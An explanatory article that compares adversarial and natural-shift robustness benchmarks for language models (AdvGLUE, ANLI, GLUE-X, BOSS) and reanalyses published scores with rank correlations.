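# Whether adversarial robustness and natural-shift robustness correlate in language models

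## What are the two kinds of robustness, and what would it mean for them to correlate?

Robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps answering correctly when its inputs differ from its training data. Researchers have mostly studied two kinds in language models. *Adversarial robustness* is accuracy on inputs that someone built or selected to make models fail, but that a human would still answer correctly. *Natural-shift robustness*, often called out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, is accuracy on ordinary text that comes from a different source, domain or period than the training data and that nobody picked to fool a model.

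If the two kinds of robustness correlated strongly, natural-shift tests could stand in for adversarial tests, which are expensive because people have to check that each altered text still fits its original label. Natural-shift tests can often reuse existing labelled data. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes robustness as "a collection of related capabilities", which leaves open how closely they are related. Most side-by-side measurements come from models from 2019 to 2024, which are well behind the systems of late 2026.

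A sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews positive or negative, shows the difference. Take three texts:

- a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd."
- the same review after an adversarial edit: "film" becomes "films"
- a review from a shopping site (an invented example): "Lid snapped off after a week, get the steel one instead."

A human reads all three as negative. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found the edit by attacking BERT, an early Google language model that they had trained on film reviews. The extra "s" reversed the model's classification. Other attacks insert typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish".

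The shopping review wasn't designed to fool a classifier, but one trained only on film reviews may still mislabel it, because people use different words to complain about kettles. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured a shift in the opposite direction by training T5-large, another Google model, on Amazon product reviews. It correctly labelled 90.94% of held-out Amazon reviews, 75.16% of film reviews from the SST dataset, and 49.90% of tweets.

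### Average case and worst case

Write P for the distribution that supplied the training data, Q for a new one, and f for the model. In-distribution accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the chance that f labels a fresh example from P correctly:

C(f) = Pr[ f(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from P

Natural-shift accuracy has the same form with a different source:

N(f) = Pr[ f(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from Q

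Adversarial accuracy keeps the source and changes the inputs. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, give the usual definition, which comes from image recognition. For each input x, find the perturbation δ that most increases the model's loss, with δ no larger than a bound ε, and score the model on x + δ. For text, a set A(x) of allowed rewrites, which includes x itself, takes the place of the bound:

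R(f) = Pr[ f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x) ], with (x, y) drawn from P

R can never exceed C, because one successful rewrite is enough to count as a failure. N can exceed C, as it did when the T5-large model above scored 92.69% on IMDb film reviews, higher than on the Amazon reviews it was trained on, probably because IMDb has no neutral reviews for it to misclassify.

N is an average over the same texts for every model, whereas R is measured on worst-case rewrites, which can differ between models. Nobody can try every rewrite in A(x), so attackers search for damaging ones. The search can miss some, so the accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on R.

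Fixed test suites are a further step away from the worst case, because their texts were chosen for fooling other models. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attacked a few *surrogate models* and kept the texts that fooled all of them as a test for other models, calling the result "approximately worst-case". *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of test adversarial transferability, and reserves "adversarial robustness" for attacks on the model under test. By that definition, most published "adversarial robustness" scores on fixed suites are transferability scores.

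*Challenge sets* are examples written by experts or generated from templates to test one weakness, such as handling negation. They belong to neither kind, though different papers classify them as one or the other. Gokhale and colleagues use stress tests for natural language inference models as out-of-domain data, while AdvGLUE includes them as adversarial data.

### Why text has no small perturbation

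An image is a grid of numbers, so the distance between two images is easy to compute. People can't see a small enough change, and the gradient points towards the most damaging change. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that text has neither a clear distance between two sentences nor a gradient with respect to a discrete word.

Models turn words into vectors, but adding noise to a word's vector and taking the nearest real word may change the meaning, as Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. Invisibility can't be the standard for an allowed change either, because in text "all changes are perceptible" (*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

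What has to survive the edit is the correct answer. If an edit turns a good review into a bad one, a model that changes its verdict has made no mistake, a point that *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) makes for sentiment analysis and reading comprehension alike. Morris and colleagues therefore define the allowed edits through four constraints, which an attacker adopts or drops according to purpose:

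- the meaning stays the same
- the grammar stays sound
- the characters largely overlap with the original
- a reader would not suspect tampering

The choice has large effects on the score. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits of two well-known synonym attacks preserved meaning, and the answers averaged 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 is "agree". When the researchers tightened the constraints on one of these attacks, TextFooler, to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% because the set A(x) had shrunk, even though the models were no more robust.

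AdvGLUE reports the same problem. Before filtering, around 90% of its automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators too. The choice of Q in a natural-shift test is also arbitrary. So any measured correlation between the two kinds of robustness holds for one choice of edits and one new source, and may differ for another pair.

### Three questions under one word

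Papers use "correlate" for at least three relations:

1. **Across models.** Do models that rank high on one test rank high on the other?
2. **Across interventions.** Does a training method or defence that raises one kind of robustness raise the other in the same model?
3. **At equal clean accuracy.** Among models that are equally good on ordinary held-out data, do the two kinds still go together?

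Someone choosing between finished models needs to know whether the two kinds of robustness correlate across models. A developer who has tested a defence against typos, and hopes it also helps on medical text, needs to know whether interventions that improve one kind tend to improve the other. Anyone who suspects that better models are simply better at everything can compare models at equal clean accuracy. The same idea underlies *effective robustness*, which is accuracy on a shifted test beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

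The correlation can differ between models even within one set of experiments. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Mixtral-8x7b on two adversarial and two shifted benchmarks, with and without prompting strategies meant to improve robustness. For each model, they plotted the normalised scores of the three or four strategies, fitted a line, and called its slope the correlation. This was neutral for Llama2-7b, negative for Llama2-13b and positive for Mixtral-8x7b.

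That is thin evidence about interventions, since they acknowledge that one strategy's poor result on one benchmark strongly affected the negative slope. Without any intervention, Mixtral beats Llama2-13b, which beats Llama2-7b, on both shifted benchmarks and one of the two adversarial ones. On the other adversarial benchmark, Llama2-13b leads Mixtral by 0.4 points. The model rankings therefore nearly agree across benchmarks, while the slopes for interventions point in three directions, but three models are too few to settle whether the two kinds of robustness correlate.

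An invented table makes the separation cleaner. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clean | Shifted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 58 | 32 |
| B | 70 | 62 | 28 |
| C | 80 | 68 | 42 |
| D | 80 | 72 | 38 |
| E | 90 | 78 | 52 |
| F | 90 | 82 | 48 |
| C after adversarial training | 80 | 68 | 50 |

Whether the two kinds of robustness correlate in this table depends on the comparison. Across the six original models, scores on the two tests largely rise together, with E and F highest on both and A and B lowest. Adversarial training raises C's score on the adversarial test by 8 points but has no effect on its score on shifted text. Within each pair of models with equal clean accuracy, the one that does better on shifted text does worse on adversarial text.

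### Measuring agreement between rankings

Two statistics put a number on how far two tests order the same models alike. Both run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Spearman's rho uses the gap d between a model's rank on one test and its rank on the other. For n models without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both tests put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

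τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

In the invented table, each of the six models moves by one place, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Of the 15 pairs, 12 are concordant and 3 discordant, so τ = 0.6. Tau is easier to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the chance that both tests rank two randomly chosen models in the same order, here 80%. Some caution is needed with so few models, since six models in random order would reach a rho of 0.83 or more about 3% of the time.

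With either statistic, one still has to choose whether to rank models by their accuracy on the harder test or by their *robustness drop*, the fall from clean accuracy, measured in points or as a share of clean accuracy. In the invented table, the result depends on this choice. Ranking by accuracy gives a ρ of 0.83, and ranking by the proportional drop gives 0.2. Ranking by the drop in points gives exactly opposite orders on the two tests, because B, D and F lose 8 points on shifted text and 42 on adversarial text, while A, C and E lose 12 and 38.

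Real tables are less extreme. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a natural-shift suite, ranks 19 fine-tuned models by both shifted accuracy and relative drop. T5-small comes 12th by shifted accuracy and 5th by relative drop, while ELECTRA-base comes 8th and 15th. The two rankings still agree well overall, with ρ = 0.86 and τ = 0.73 (own calculation from the published ranks).

Each choice has a weakness. Accuracy also reflects how good a model is at the task in general. The drop in accuracy can make weak models look robust because they have less accuracy to lose, and a classifier that guesses at random has no drop. The drop also includes whatever makes the new texts harder for anyone. Human annotators' scores on GLUE-X fell too, from 87.10% to 80.14%.

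Adversarial papers often report the relative drop as *attack success rate*, the share of correctly answered items for which the attack finds an edit that causes an error. Gupta and colleagues' formula explicitly excludes items that the model got wrong before the attack. The rate therefore equals 1 − R/C, with R as measured by that attack, and has the same form as GLUE-X's drop ratio, 1 − N/C. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate keeps 54% accuracy under attack, while a model with 70% and 30% keeps 49%. The second model looks more robust by success rate but less robust by accuracy. Comparing one paper's success rates with another paper's shifted accuracies can therefore produce a disagreement only because one measure is a relative drop and the other is an accuracy.

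### Fine-tuned and prompted models

The definitions assume a known training distribution P. For a *fine-tuned* model, which developers train on a task's labelled data, P is that dataset. A *prompted* model gets only instructions or a few examples, and its developers rarely disclose its training data, so P is usually unknown.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, faced this difficulty when they looked for text that would be new to ChatGPT. They chose two datasets from 2022, Flipkart product reviews and DDXPlus medical diagnoses, because the model's training data reportedly dated from 2021. They concede that the model may have seen similar material, and rely on the datasets being newer to produce the shift. This design also lacks a matching clean score, so researchers can report accuracy on the new text but not how much it dropped.

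Another approach puts the shift inside the prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) took the worked examples from one sentiment dataset and the test items from another. With Rotten Tomatoes examples and SST-2 test items, accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model to 92% for the largest. This is a mild test of natural shift, since SST-2 also consists of film-review sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes website.

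Adversarial attacks also change, because an attacker can now edit the instruction instead of the review. One of the two adversarial benchmarks in Yang and Tab's study uses this kind of attack.

Yuan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on plenty of task data beat large prompted models on in-distribution text, but that the large models, given a few examples in the prompt, did better on shifted text. Rankings that pool fine-tuned and prompted models therefore need care, because models can rank differently on clean and shifted accuracy as a result of how they learned the task, even if the two rankings would agree within each group.

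## What do the test suites contain, and do they keep the two kinds apart?

A correlation between an adversarial suite and a natural-shift suite means little if both contain the same kind of text. The comparison uses two adversarial suites, AdvGLUE and ANLI, and two natural-shift suites, GLUE-X and BOSS. The natural-shift suites do not fully separate the two kinds. GLUE-X includes one challenge set, and people or programs built or picked the text in four of BOSS's 15 shifted test sets to make models fail.

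### AdvGLUE

GLUE is a 2018 collection of English language-understanding tasks, and AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of five of them. The five are classifying sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), detecting duplicate questions (QQP) and three forms of natural language inference (MNLI, QNLI and RTE), where a model typically decides whether one text follows from another. Wang and colleagues left out GLUE's grammar task, CoLA, because it had no well-defined automatic attack.

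They used 14 methods to produce the examples:

- Five change words. TextBugger inserts typos, while TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO find substitutes through word vectors, a language model's guesses and a knowledge base respectively. CompAttack combines these strategies.
- Three rewrite sentences. SCPN paraphrases to fit a syntactic template, T3 perturbs a vector for the sentence's syntax tree, and AdvFever applies fixed rewriting rules.
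- Two add distractions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true".
- Four are existing hand-built collections: CheckList, StressTest, ANLI and AdvSQuAD.

The first eight methods start from GLUE's development sentences. Wang and colleagues ran these methods against three surrogate models (BERT, its stronger successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models) and then applied four filters. The last column gives the share of word-level examples that each filter removed, averaged over the five tasks. I calculated these averages from the published rates.

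| Filter | An example stays if | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | it also fools the other two surrogates | 54.6% |
| Fidelity | the edit changes at most 15% of the words | 25.9% |
| Consensus | at least four of five annotators agree on a label | 7.7% |
| Label | the agreed label is the original one | 4.6% |

About 7% of the examples survived. These figures don't support the abstract's explanation that the rest had changed the meaning or misled annotators. More than half of all examples were dropped because they failed to fool every surrogate, which doesn't show whether their meaning changed. The word limit is also only a rough proxy for meaning. Still, the attacks did poorly with annotators, who saw only about 20 in every 100 examples and rejected about 12 of those, or roughly three in five.

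Human accuracy on the finished examples, between 85% and 92% depending on the task, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues scored one randomly chosen annotator against the majority vote, on items where at least four of the five annotators agreed, so the expected score can't fall below 80%.

Wang and colleagues didn't apply the filters to the distractions and the hand-built collections, because they considered these valid by construction or already checked by people. These make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, or 35%. Many of these items don't target a particular model. CheckList, for instance, fills templates that test negation and the order of events, as in "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." The StressTest items test numerical reasoning.

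### ANLI

Crowdworkers wrote the adversarial examples in ANLI. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a short passage and a target label (entailment, contradiction or neutral), and asked for a sentence that fit the label but that a live model would misclassify. If the model classified it correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

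One passage contrasts melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand fighting, with ranged ones. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, and the model labeled it an entailment. Two other people then checked each example the model got wrong, and a third broke ties, as was needed here.

After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new examples to the training data and trained a stronger opponent for the next.

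| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Training items | Test items | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa ensemble | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Retrained RoBERTa ensemble | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The last column gives the share of the workers' examples that the model got wrong and the checkers confirmed. Only confirmed errors entered the test sets, so the round 1 model scores zero on its own test set. The training sets also include examples that the model answered correctly.

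ANLI and AdvGLUE's automatic attacks are both adversarial, but they make models fail in different ways. A typo attack doesn't make the reasoning harder, whereas ANLI's writers could and did. An expert annotated 500 development examples from each round and found that an average of 58% needed outside facts or further reasoning. The expert flagged only about 3% as ambiguous or debatable.

ANLI examples also have no unedited originals. A researcher can compare a model's answers before and after an AdvGLUE typo, but the clean score for ANLI has to come from another dataset, usually MNLI or SNLI. The robustness drop therefore includes the effects of every difference between the two datasets.

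One of those differences is the source of the passages, which Nie and colleagues deliberately varied in round 3 to study robustness under "domain transfer". Even the Wikipedia passages are unlike MNLI's premises, which average about 19 words, compared with 54 in ANLI. For a model trained on MNLI, ANLI therefore combines a natural shift with adversarially written examples, and the model's score can't separate their effects.

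### GLUE-X

GLUE-X uses GLUE's training data but different test data. For example, a model that learned sentiment from SST-2's film reviews must label reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. Yang and colleagues distinguish the suite from ANLI and AdvGLUE, which they say test robustness and stability rather than generalisation, and they describe their own test data as genuine.

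The number of test sets depends on how one counts. Yang and colleagues give 15, while the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) gives 16. Yang and colleagues' list has 16 pairings of a training set with a test set but only 14 different datasets, because SICK and a set of Twitter paraphrases each appear twice.

Most of the test sets are existing collections, but Yang and colleagues built one themselves, the Grammar Test, which has 304,277 items from high-school English exams. They turned multiple-choice questions into complete texts, labeling those with the right answer acceptable English and those with a wrong answer unacceptable. Exam writers choose wrong answers to catch students, so this set is harder than a random sample of learners' mistakes would be, but the wrong answers were not chosen to fool a model.

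HANS, by contrast, consists of sentence pairs generated from templates. The sentences in each pair share most of their words but may differ in meaning. An invented example is "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets such pairs wrong. HANS supplies 60,000 of the 86,527 test items for RTE, and the rest come from SciTail. If the two sets count equally within RTE, and RTE counts as one of eight tasks, HANS makes up a sixteenth of the GLUE-X average.

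Some of GLUE-X's other shifts are very mild. It tests MNLI models on MNLI-mismatched, a second test set from the same project with different genres. Yuan and colleagues did not use both halves of MNLI in BOSS because they found them too similar. Their T5-large model trained on MNLI scored 89.40% on MNLI and 87.32% on SNLI, another of GLUE-X's shifted sets. Tests like these bring the GLUE-X average closer to clean accuracy.

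For the human baseline, annotators saw a few examples from the training source and then labelled 1,000 items from each test set, usually with two people per item. The paper gives two figures for the average human score, 80.14% and 81.3%. It also contains two versions of the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP, which Yang and colleagues were still revising. Each version produces one of the two averages (own calculation).

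### BOSS

Yuan and colleagues argued that the datasets in earlier natural-shift suites, including GLUE-X, were chosen by popularity. Their own suite, BOSS, covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and so on) and extractive question answering (marking the answer in a passage). Each of these five tasks has one large training set and three shifted test sets.

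To choose the test sets, they first measured how similar each candidate was to the training set. They used SimCSE, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, averaged the vectors over each dataset, and took the cosine between the averages, scaled so that identical datasets score 100. They then trained a model on the training set and tested it on every candidate. They favoured candidates with low similarity and a large drop in performance, and took at most one test set from each text source.

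Yuan and colleagues also wanted an adversarial set for each language-understanding task, so they relaxed the similarity rule. The result is clearest in question answering, where the training set is SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The scores are for a T5 model trained on SQuAD.

| Dataset | Similarity to SQuAD | F1 score | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 100 | 93.14 | as training set |
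| AdvQA | 96.29 | 51.19 | yes |
| SearchQA | 69.22 | 37.47 | yes |
| NewsQA | 51.98 | 63.77 | yes |
| SQuAD Shifts | 42.83 | 89.02 | no |

SQuAD Shifts applies SQuAD's own procedure to passages from newer sources, including the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon. It is the least similar to SQuAD of all the candidates and a very clean example of natural shift, but Yuan and colleagues dropped it because the model performed well on it. AdvQA, from *Beat the AI* (2020), keeps SQuAD's passages but uses new questions that people wrote to defeat a model. Because the passages are the same, almost none of the 42-point drop on AdvQA can come from a new source of text.

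The sentiment tests include a similar case, *DynaSent*, which Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) built in two rounds that BOSS merges. For the first round, they searched eight million Yelp reviews for sentences that a RoBERTa model had probably misclassified. Half of their sample came from one-star reviews where the model classified a sentence as positive, or five-star reviews where it classified one as negative. Five crowdworkers then labelled each sentence, and the model performs at chance on this round's final test set. For the second round, crowdworkers wrote or edited sentences to fool a retrained model.

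The first-round sentences are natural, in that ordinary customers wrote them, but they were selected adversarially. T5-large, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 89.25% on ordinary Yelp reviews and 47.38% on DynaSent, although those two datasets have a SimCSE similarity score of 88.99 out of 100. Selection is probably the main reason for the gap, but DynaSent also contains single sentences labeled by crowdworkers, while the Yelp set contains whole reviews with star ratings.

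The toxicity tests are the furthest from natural text. Yuan and colleagues found no suitable adversarial set for this task, so they built AdvCivil by running an automatic attack on comments from Civil Comments, the training source. The attack adds typos and distracting sentences. Three annotators removed examples whose label or meaning the attack had not preserved, which left 823. AdvCivil's similarity to the training set is 95.17.

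The second toxicity set, ToxiGen, contains statements about 13 minority groups that GPT-3 wrote. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, generated most of the 274,186 statements by ordinary sampling. For 14,174 of them, about 5%, they used a method called ALICE, which brings a toxicity classifier into the choice of each word:

log p(next word) ∝ λ₁ log p(next word, according to GPT-3) + λ₂ log p(wrong class, according to the classifier)

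With both weights at 0.5, GPT-3 keeps the sentence fluent while the classifier's score steers it towards text that the classifier will mislabel, as "benign" if the prompt is toxic and as "toxic" if the prompt is benign. The 5% applies to the whole dataset, and the share may differ in the test portion that BOSS uses.

The third toxicity set, Implicit Hate, consists of real tweets. Yuan and colleagues chose it over another Twitter collection partly because its veiled insults are more challenging.

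For the inference set *WANLI* (2022), GPT-3 wrote new examples that imitate difficult patterns in MNLI, and crowdworkers revised and labelled them. Its similarity to MNLI is 85.23. Yuan and colleagues kept it because its origin explained the resemblance, although they excluded SNLI as too close, with a lower similarity of 47.42.

### Where the suites overlap

The table sorts every component by how its examples were produced. "Optimised" means that an algorithm built or selected the text against a model. "Human-adversarial" means that people did so with a model in the loop. "Natural" includes sentences that crowdworkers wrote on request, as long as they weren't trying to beat a model.

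| Suite | Optimised | Human-adversarial | Challenge set | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | Five word-level and three sentence-rewriting attacks (3,218 items) | ANLI (193) | Distractions (1,013), CheckList (303), StressTest (194), AdvSQuAD (57) | None |
| ANLI | None | All three rounds | None | None |
| GLUE-X | None | None | HANS | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart, Grammar Test, SICK, MNLI-mismatched, SNLI, NewsQA, SciTail, QQP, MRPC, Twitter |
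| BOSS | AdvCivil, part of ToxiGen | DynaSent, ANLI, AdvQA | WANLI, rest of ToxiGen | SemEval, SST, Implicit Hate, ContractNLI, CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT, NewsQA, SearchQA |

A few placements are debatable. AdvSQuAD could be called adversarial, because it adds a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but isn't. ToxiGen and WANLI fit no column well, because a machine wrote the text but mostly without a target model. DynaSent's first round could go under "optimised", since a model's predictions guided the search and no one wrote anything new. Under any of these choices, DynaSent, ANLI, AdvQA and AdvCivil would stay out of the natural column.

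By this count, nine of BOSS's 15 shifted sets are natural, four are adversarial and two are machine-written. *Robustness in Large Language Models* nevertheless lists BOSS as a test of natural shifts "encountered in the real world", even though it names the adversarial sets DynaSent, ANLI and AdvQA among its contents. Even the natural sets were chosen partly because a particular model did badly on them, so BOSS selects whole datasets against that model.

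What counts as a "natural shift" also depends on the training data. GLUE-X trains models on film reviews from SST and tests them on Amazon reviews, while BOSS does the reverse.

### What overlap does to a correlation

The simplest problem arises when the same dataset sits on both sides. Suppose a researcher correlates models' ANLI scores with their average on BOSS's three inference sets, one of which is ANLI. If k sets have equally spread scores and every pair correlates at r, any one of them correlates with the average of all k at:

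√( (1 + (k − 1)r) / k )

If the three sets are unrelated (pairwise r = 0), ANLI still correlates at 0.58 with their average, because that average includes ANLI. If pairwise r = 0.5, ANLI correlates at 0.58 with the average of the other two sets and at 0.82 with the average of all three. With all 15 BOSS sets in the average, the artificial correlation at r = 0 falls to 0.26.

AdvGLUE and BOSS also share ANLI, but this overlap hardly matters. ANLI supplies 193 of AdvGLUE's 1,864 MNLI items. It therefore makes up about 2% of an AdvGLUE average over five tasks, and it makes up one fifteenth of an equal-weight BOSS average.

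Sharing a kind of test can affect the correlation between two suites far more than sharing a dataset. In an extreme case, BOSS's four adversarial sets would rise and fall exactly with AdvGLUE, its other 11 sets would have no relation to AdvGLUE, and all scores would be equally spread. The correlation between AdvGLUE and the BOSS average would then be 0.34 if the 11 sets all moved together, and 0.77 if they were also unrelated to one another (own calculation). A researcher could mistake either figure for evidence that adversarial and natural-shift robustness are correlated, when it only reflects the adversarial tests in both suites.

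Scores on real adversarial sets are not so perfectly correlated, and the bias can even go the other way. When Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of fine-tuned models, higher accuracy on Civil Comments went with lower accuracy on AdvCivil. No other shifted set in BOSS showed this pattern throughout. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models were relying more on superficial cues, which the attack removes. Including AdvCivil in a "natural" average could therefore hide a real correlation between accuracy on the natural sets and clean accuracy.

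Test sets on which models' scores differ widely also have more influence on a ranking by average score, even when all sets are weighted equally. In the same experiments, ANLI accuracy stayed between roughly 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while AdvQA scores ranged from near zero to about 50. AdvQA would therefore affect the ranking much more than ANLI.

Challenge sets add a third influence. HANS tests whether a model mistakes shared words for entailment, and Wang and colleagues included AdvGLUE's distractions partly to see whether similar wording misleads models. A model that overcame this weakness could score higher on both suites without getting better at resisting attacks or handling new sources.

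Separating the components avoids most of these problems, and the published results are detailed enough to do it. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for each type of attack, so readers can separate the optimised examples from the rest of AdvGLUE. Yang and colleagues report results for each task, so readers can exclude RTE, and HANS with it. Both suites use GLUE's training data, so the differences between them come mainly from the test texts. BOSS allows a second comparison, between its natural and adversarial sets, for models that learned each task from the same data.

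## Do the published results rank the same models alike?

AdvGLUE and GLUE-X have only four models in common, and they rank them differently. ELECTRA-large ranks first of 19 models on GLUE-X's natural shifts but third of the four shared models on AdvGLUE. The four shared models date from 2018 to 2020.

| Model | Clean GLUE, AdvGLUE paper | Clean GLUE, GLUE-X paper | GLUE-X | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
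| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 89.18 | 74.62 | 41.69 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 87.70 | 72.81 | 56.82 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 87.83 | 71.62 | 50.21 |
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 83.26 | 65.80 | 33.68 |

The last two columns correlate at ρ = 0.4, or τ = 0.33 (own calculation, as are all correlations below). Most of that agreement comes from BERT, which ranks last on both suites. Without it, ρ falls to −0.5. Neither figure means much, because 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four models give a ρ of 0.4 or more. Even perfect agreement would occur by chance once in 24 times, so these four models can't settle the question.

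Wang et al. and Yang et al. each fine-tuned their own copies of the models, which could in principle explain the disagreement. But the four models rank in the same order by average clean score in both papers, even though one averages over five tasks and the other over eight.

The choice of tasks has more effect. The grammar task CoLA, which is in GLUE-X but not AdvGLUE, accounts for 1.4 points of ELECTRA's 1.8-point lead over T5. On the five tasks in both suites, the GLUE-X averages are 81.6 for ELECTRA, 81.1 for T5, 80.8 for RoBERTa and 75.6 for BERT. The order and the correlation stay the same, but less than a point separates the top three. Also dropping RTE from both suites, to remove the HANS challenge set, moves RoBERTa ahead of T5 on GLUE-X and lowers ρ to 0.2.

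A misprint could also mislead anyone who repeats the comparison. In a separate table comparing ELECTRA with GPT-3, Yang and colleagues give ELECTRA's shifted average as 69.68, but the eight task scores in that row average 74.68. Using the lower number would put ELECTRA behind T5 and RoBERTa and make the two suites appear to agree perfectly.

### ELECTRA's low score comes from two tasks

The table splits the comparison by task. Each cell gives the GLUE-X score first and the AdvGLUE score second.

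| Task | ELECTRA | T5 | RoBERTa | BERT | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.7 / 58.6 | 93.8 / 60.6 | 93.1 / 58.5 | 91.5 / 33.0 | 0.8 |
| QNLI | 80.4 / 57.5 | 81.7 / 57.6 | 79.7 / 52.5 | 78.8 / 39.8 | 1.0 |
| QQP | 77.2 / 51.9 | 72.3 / 59.4 | 76.1 / 49.5 | 69.3 / 27.2 | 0.4 |
| MNLI | 76.9 / 17.4 | 76.4 / 43.7 | 77.3 / 45.2 | 73.3 / 27.9 | 0.4 |
| RTE | 78.7 / 23.0 | 81.5 / 62.8 | 77.8 / 45.4 | 65.0 / 40.5 | 0.4 |

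ELECTRA does far worse than chance on AdvGLUE's versions of MNLI and RTE. Random guessing would score about 33% on MNLI, which has three labels, and about 50% on RTE, which has two. ELECTRA scores 23% on RTE.

These two tasks account for 87% of ELECTRA's gap behind T5 on the AdvGLUE average. On the other three, ELECTRA averages 56.0, between T5's 59.2 and RoBERTa's 53.5. If AdvGLUE consisted of only those three tasks, its ranking would correlate with the full GLUE-X ranking at 0.8. That figure also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since restricting GLUE-X to the same three lowers it to 0.4 again.

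ELECTRA does well on other versions of these tasks. It scores above 90% on clean MNLI and clean RTE, and it ranks third and second of 19 on GLUE-X's shifted versions. On AdvGLUE's RTE test, it trails RoBERTa by 22 points. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test items, because the test has 304 items, which gives each score a standard error of at most 2.9 points. Wang and colleagues publish one score per model, so an unlucky training run could still explain the result, but only if it lowered adversarial accuracy without lowering clean accuracy.

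Other models also score below chance, and Wang and colleagues point out that BERT does so on every task. Its RTE score of 40.46% is exactly what a model would get by answering "entailment" every time, though BERT may have reached it another way.

AdvGLUE's results by attack type narrow down where ELECTRA fails. ELECTRA scores 26.9% on the ANLI items in the MNLI test and 26.3% on the StressTest items. The ANLI score is below chance, but it ties with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, for the best among the six models without special robustness training. ELECTRA's MNLI total is so low that it must have scored only about 11% to 19% on the remaining items, which are automatic attacks and distractions. Whether these items are unfairly hard for ELECTRA depends on how Wang and colleagues selected them.

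Agreement with GLUE-X depends on the choice of adversarial examples. The shared models rank T5, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, BERT under all five word-level attacks, but ELECTRA, T5, RoBERTa, BERT on the ANLI items, the same order as in GLUE-X. This match is weak evidence, because there are only 193 ANLI items and T5 beats RoBERTa by one item.

### GLUE-X follows clean accuracy more closely

Both papers also report clean GLUE scores, so each suite's scores can be compared with clean accuracy across all the models its paper tested. The AdvGLUE paper tested ten models, including six ordinary pretrained models and four versions of BERT or RoBERTa trained with the robustness methods SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT.

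| Suite | Models | ρ with clean GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE-X | All 19 | 0.95 |
| GLUE-X | The seven labelled "large" | 0.96 |
| AdvGLUE | Six pretrained models | 0.37 |
| AdvGLUE | The same without ELECTRA | 0.90 |
| AdvGLUE | All ten rows | 0.53 |
| AdvGLUE | The same without ELECTRA | 0.82 |

GLUE-X ranks these models in nearly the same order as clean GLUE, with a correlation of 0.95. The two rankings agree just as well among the seven large models, so the correlation doesn't come only from mixing small models with large ones. The biggest exception is T5-small, which ranks 17th on clean text and 12th on shifted text.

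AdvGLUE scores appear much less closely tied to clean accuracy, but mostly because of ELECTRA, which ranks first of ten models on clean GLUE and eighth on AdvGLUE. Leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.53 to 0.82. Breaking the pattern isn't reason enough to exclude ELECTRA, since its result may reflect a real difference between the two kinds of robustness. But a conclusion that depends on one model could easily change when someone tests a few more.

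The clean averages in the AdvGLUE paper are slightly inconsistent. For most models, the QQP score is the mean of accuracy and F1, but for ELECTRA and the FreeLB model it is accuracy alone, which is higher. Using accuracy for every model raises the other models' averages by about 0.3 points and leaves the order unchanged.

T5-large is the only shared model that ranks higher on robustness than on clean accuracy in both suites. It rises from third to second on GLUE-X and from seventh to third among AdvGLUE's ten rows. A correlation between the two kinds of robustness at equal clean accuracy would tend to produce this pattern, but a gain of one place on GLUE-X is weak evidence for one.

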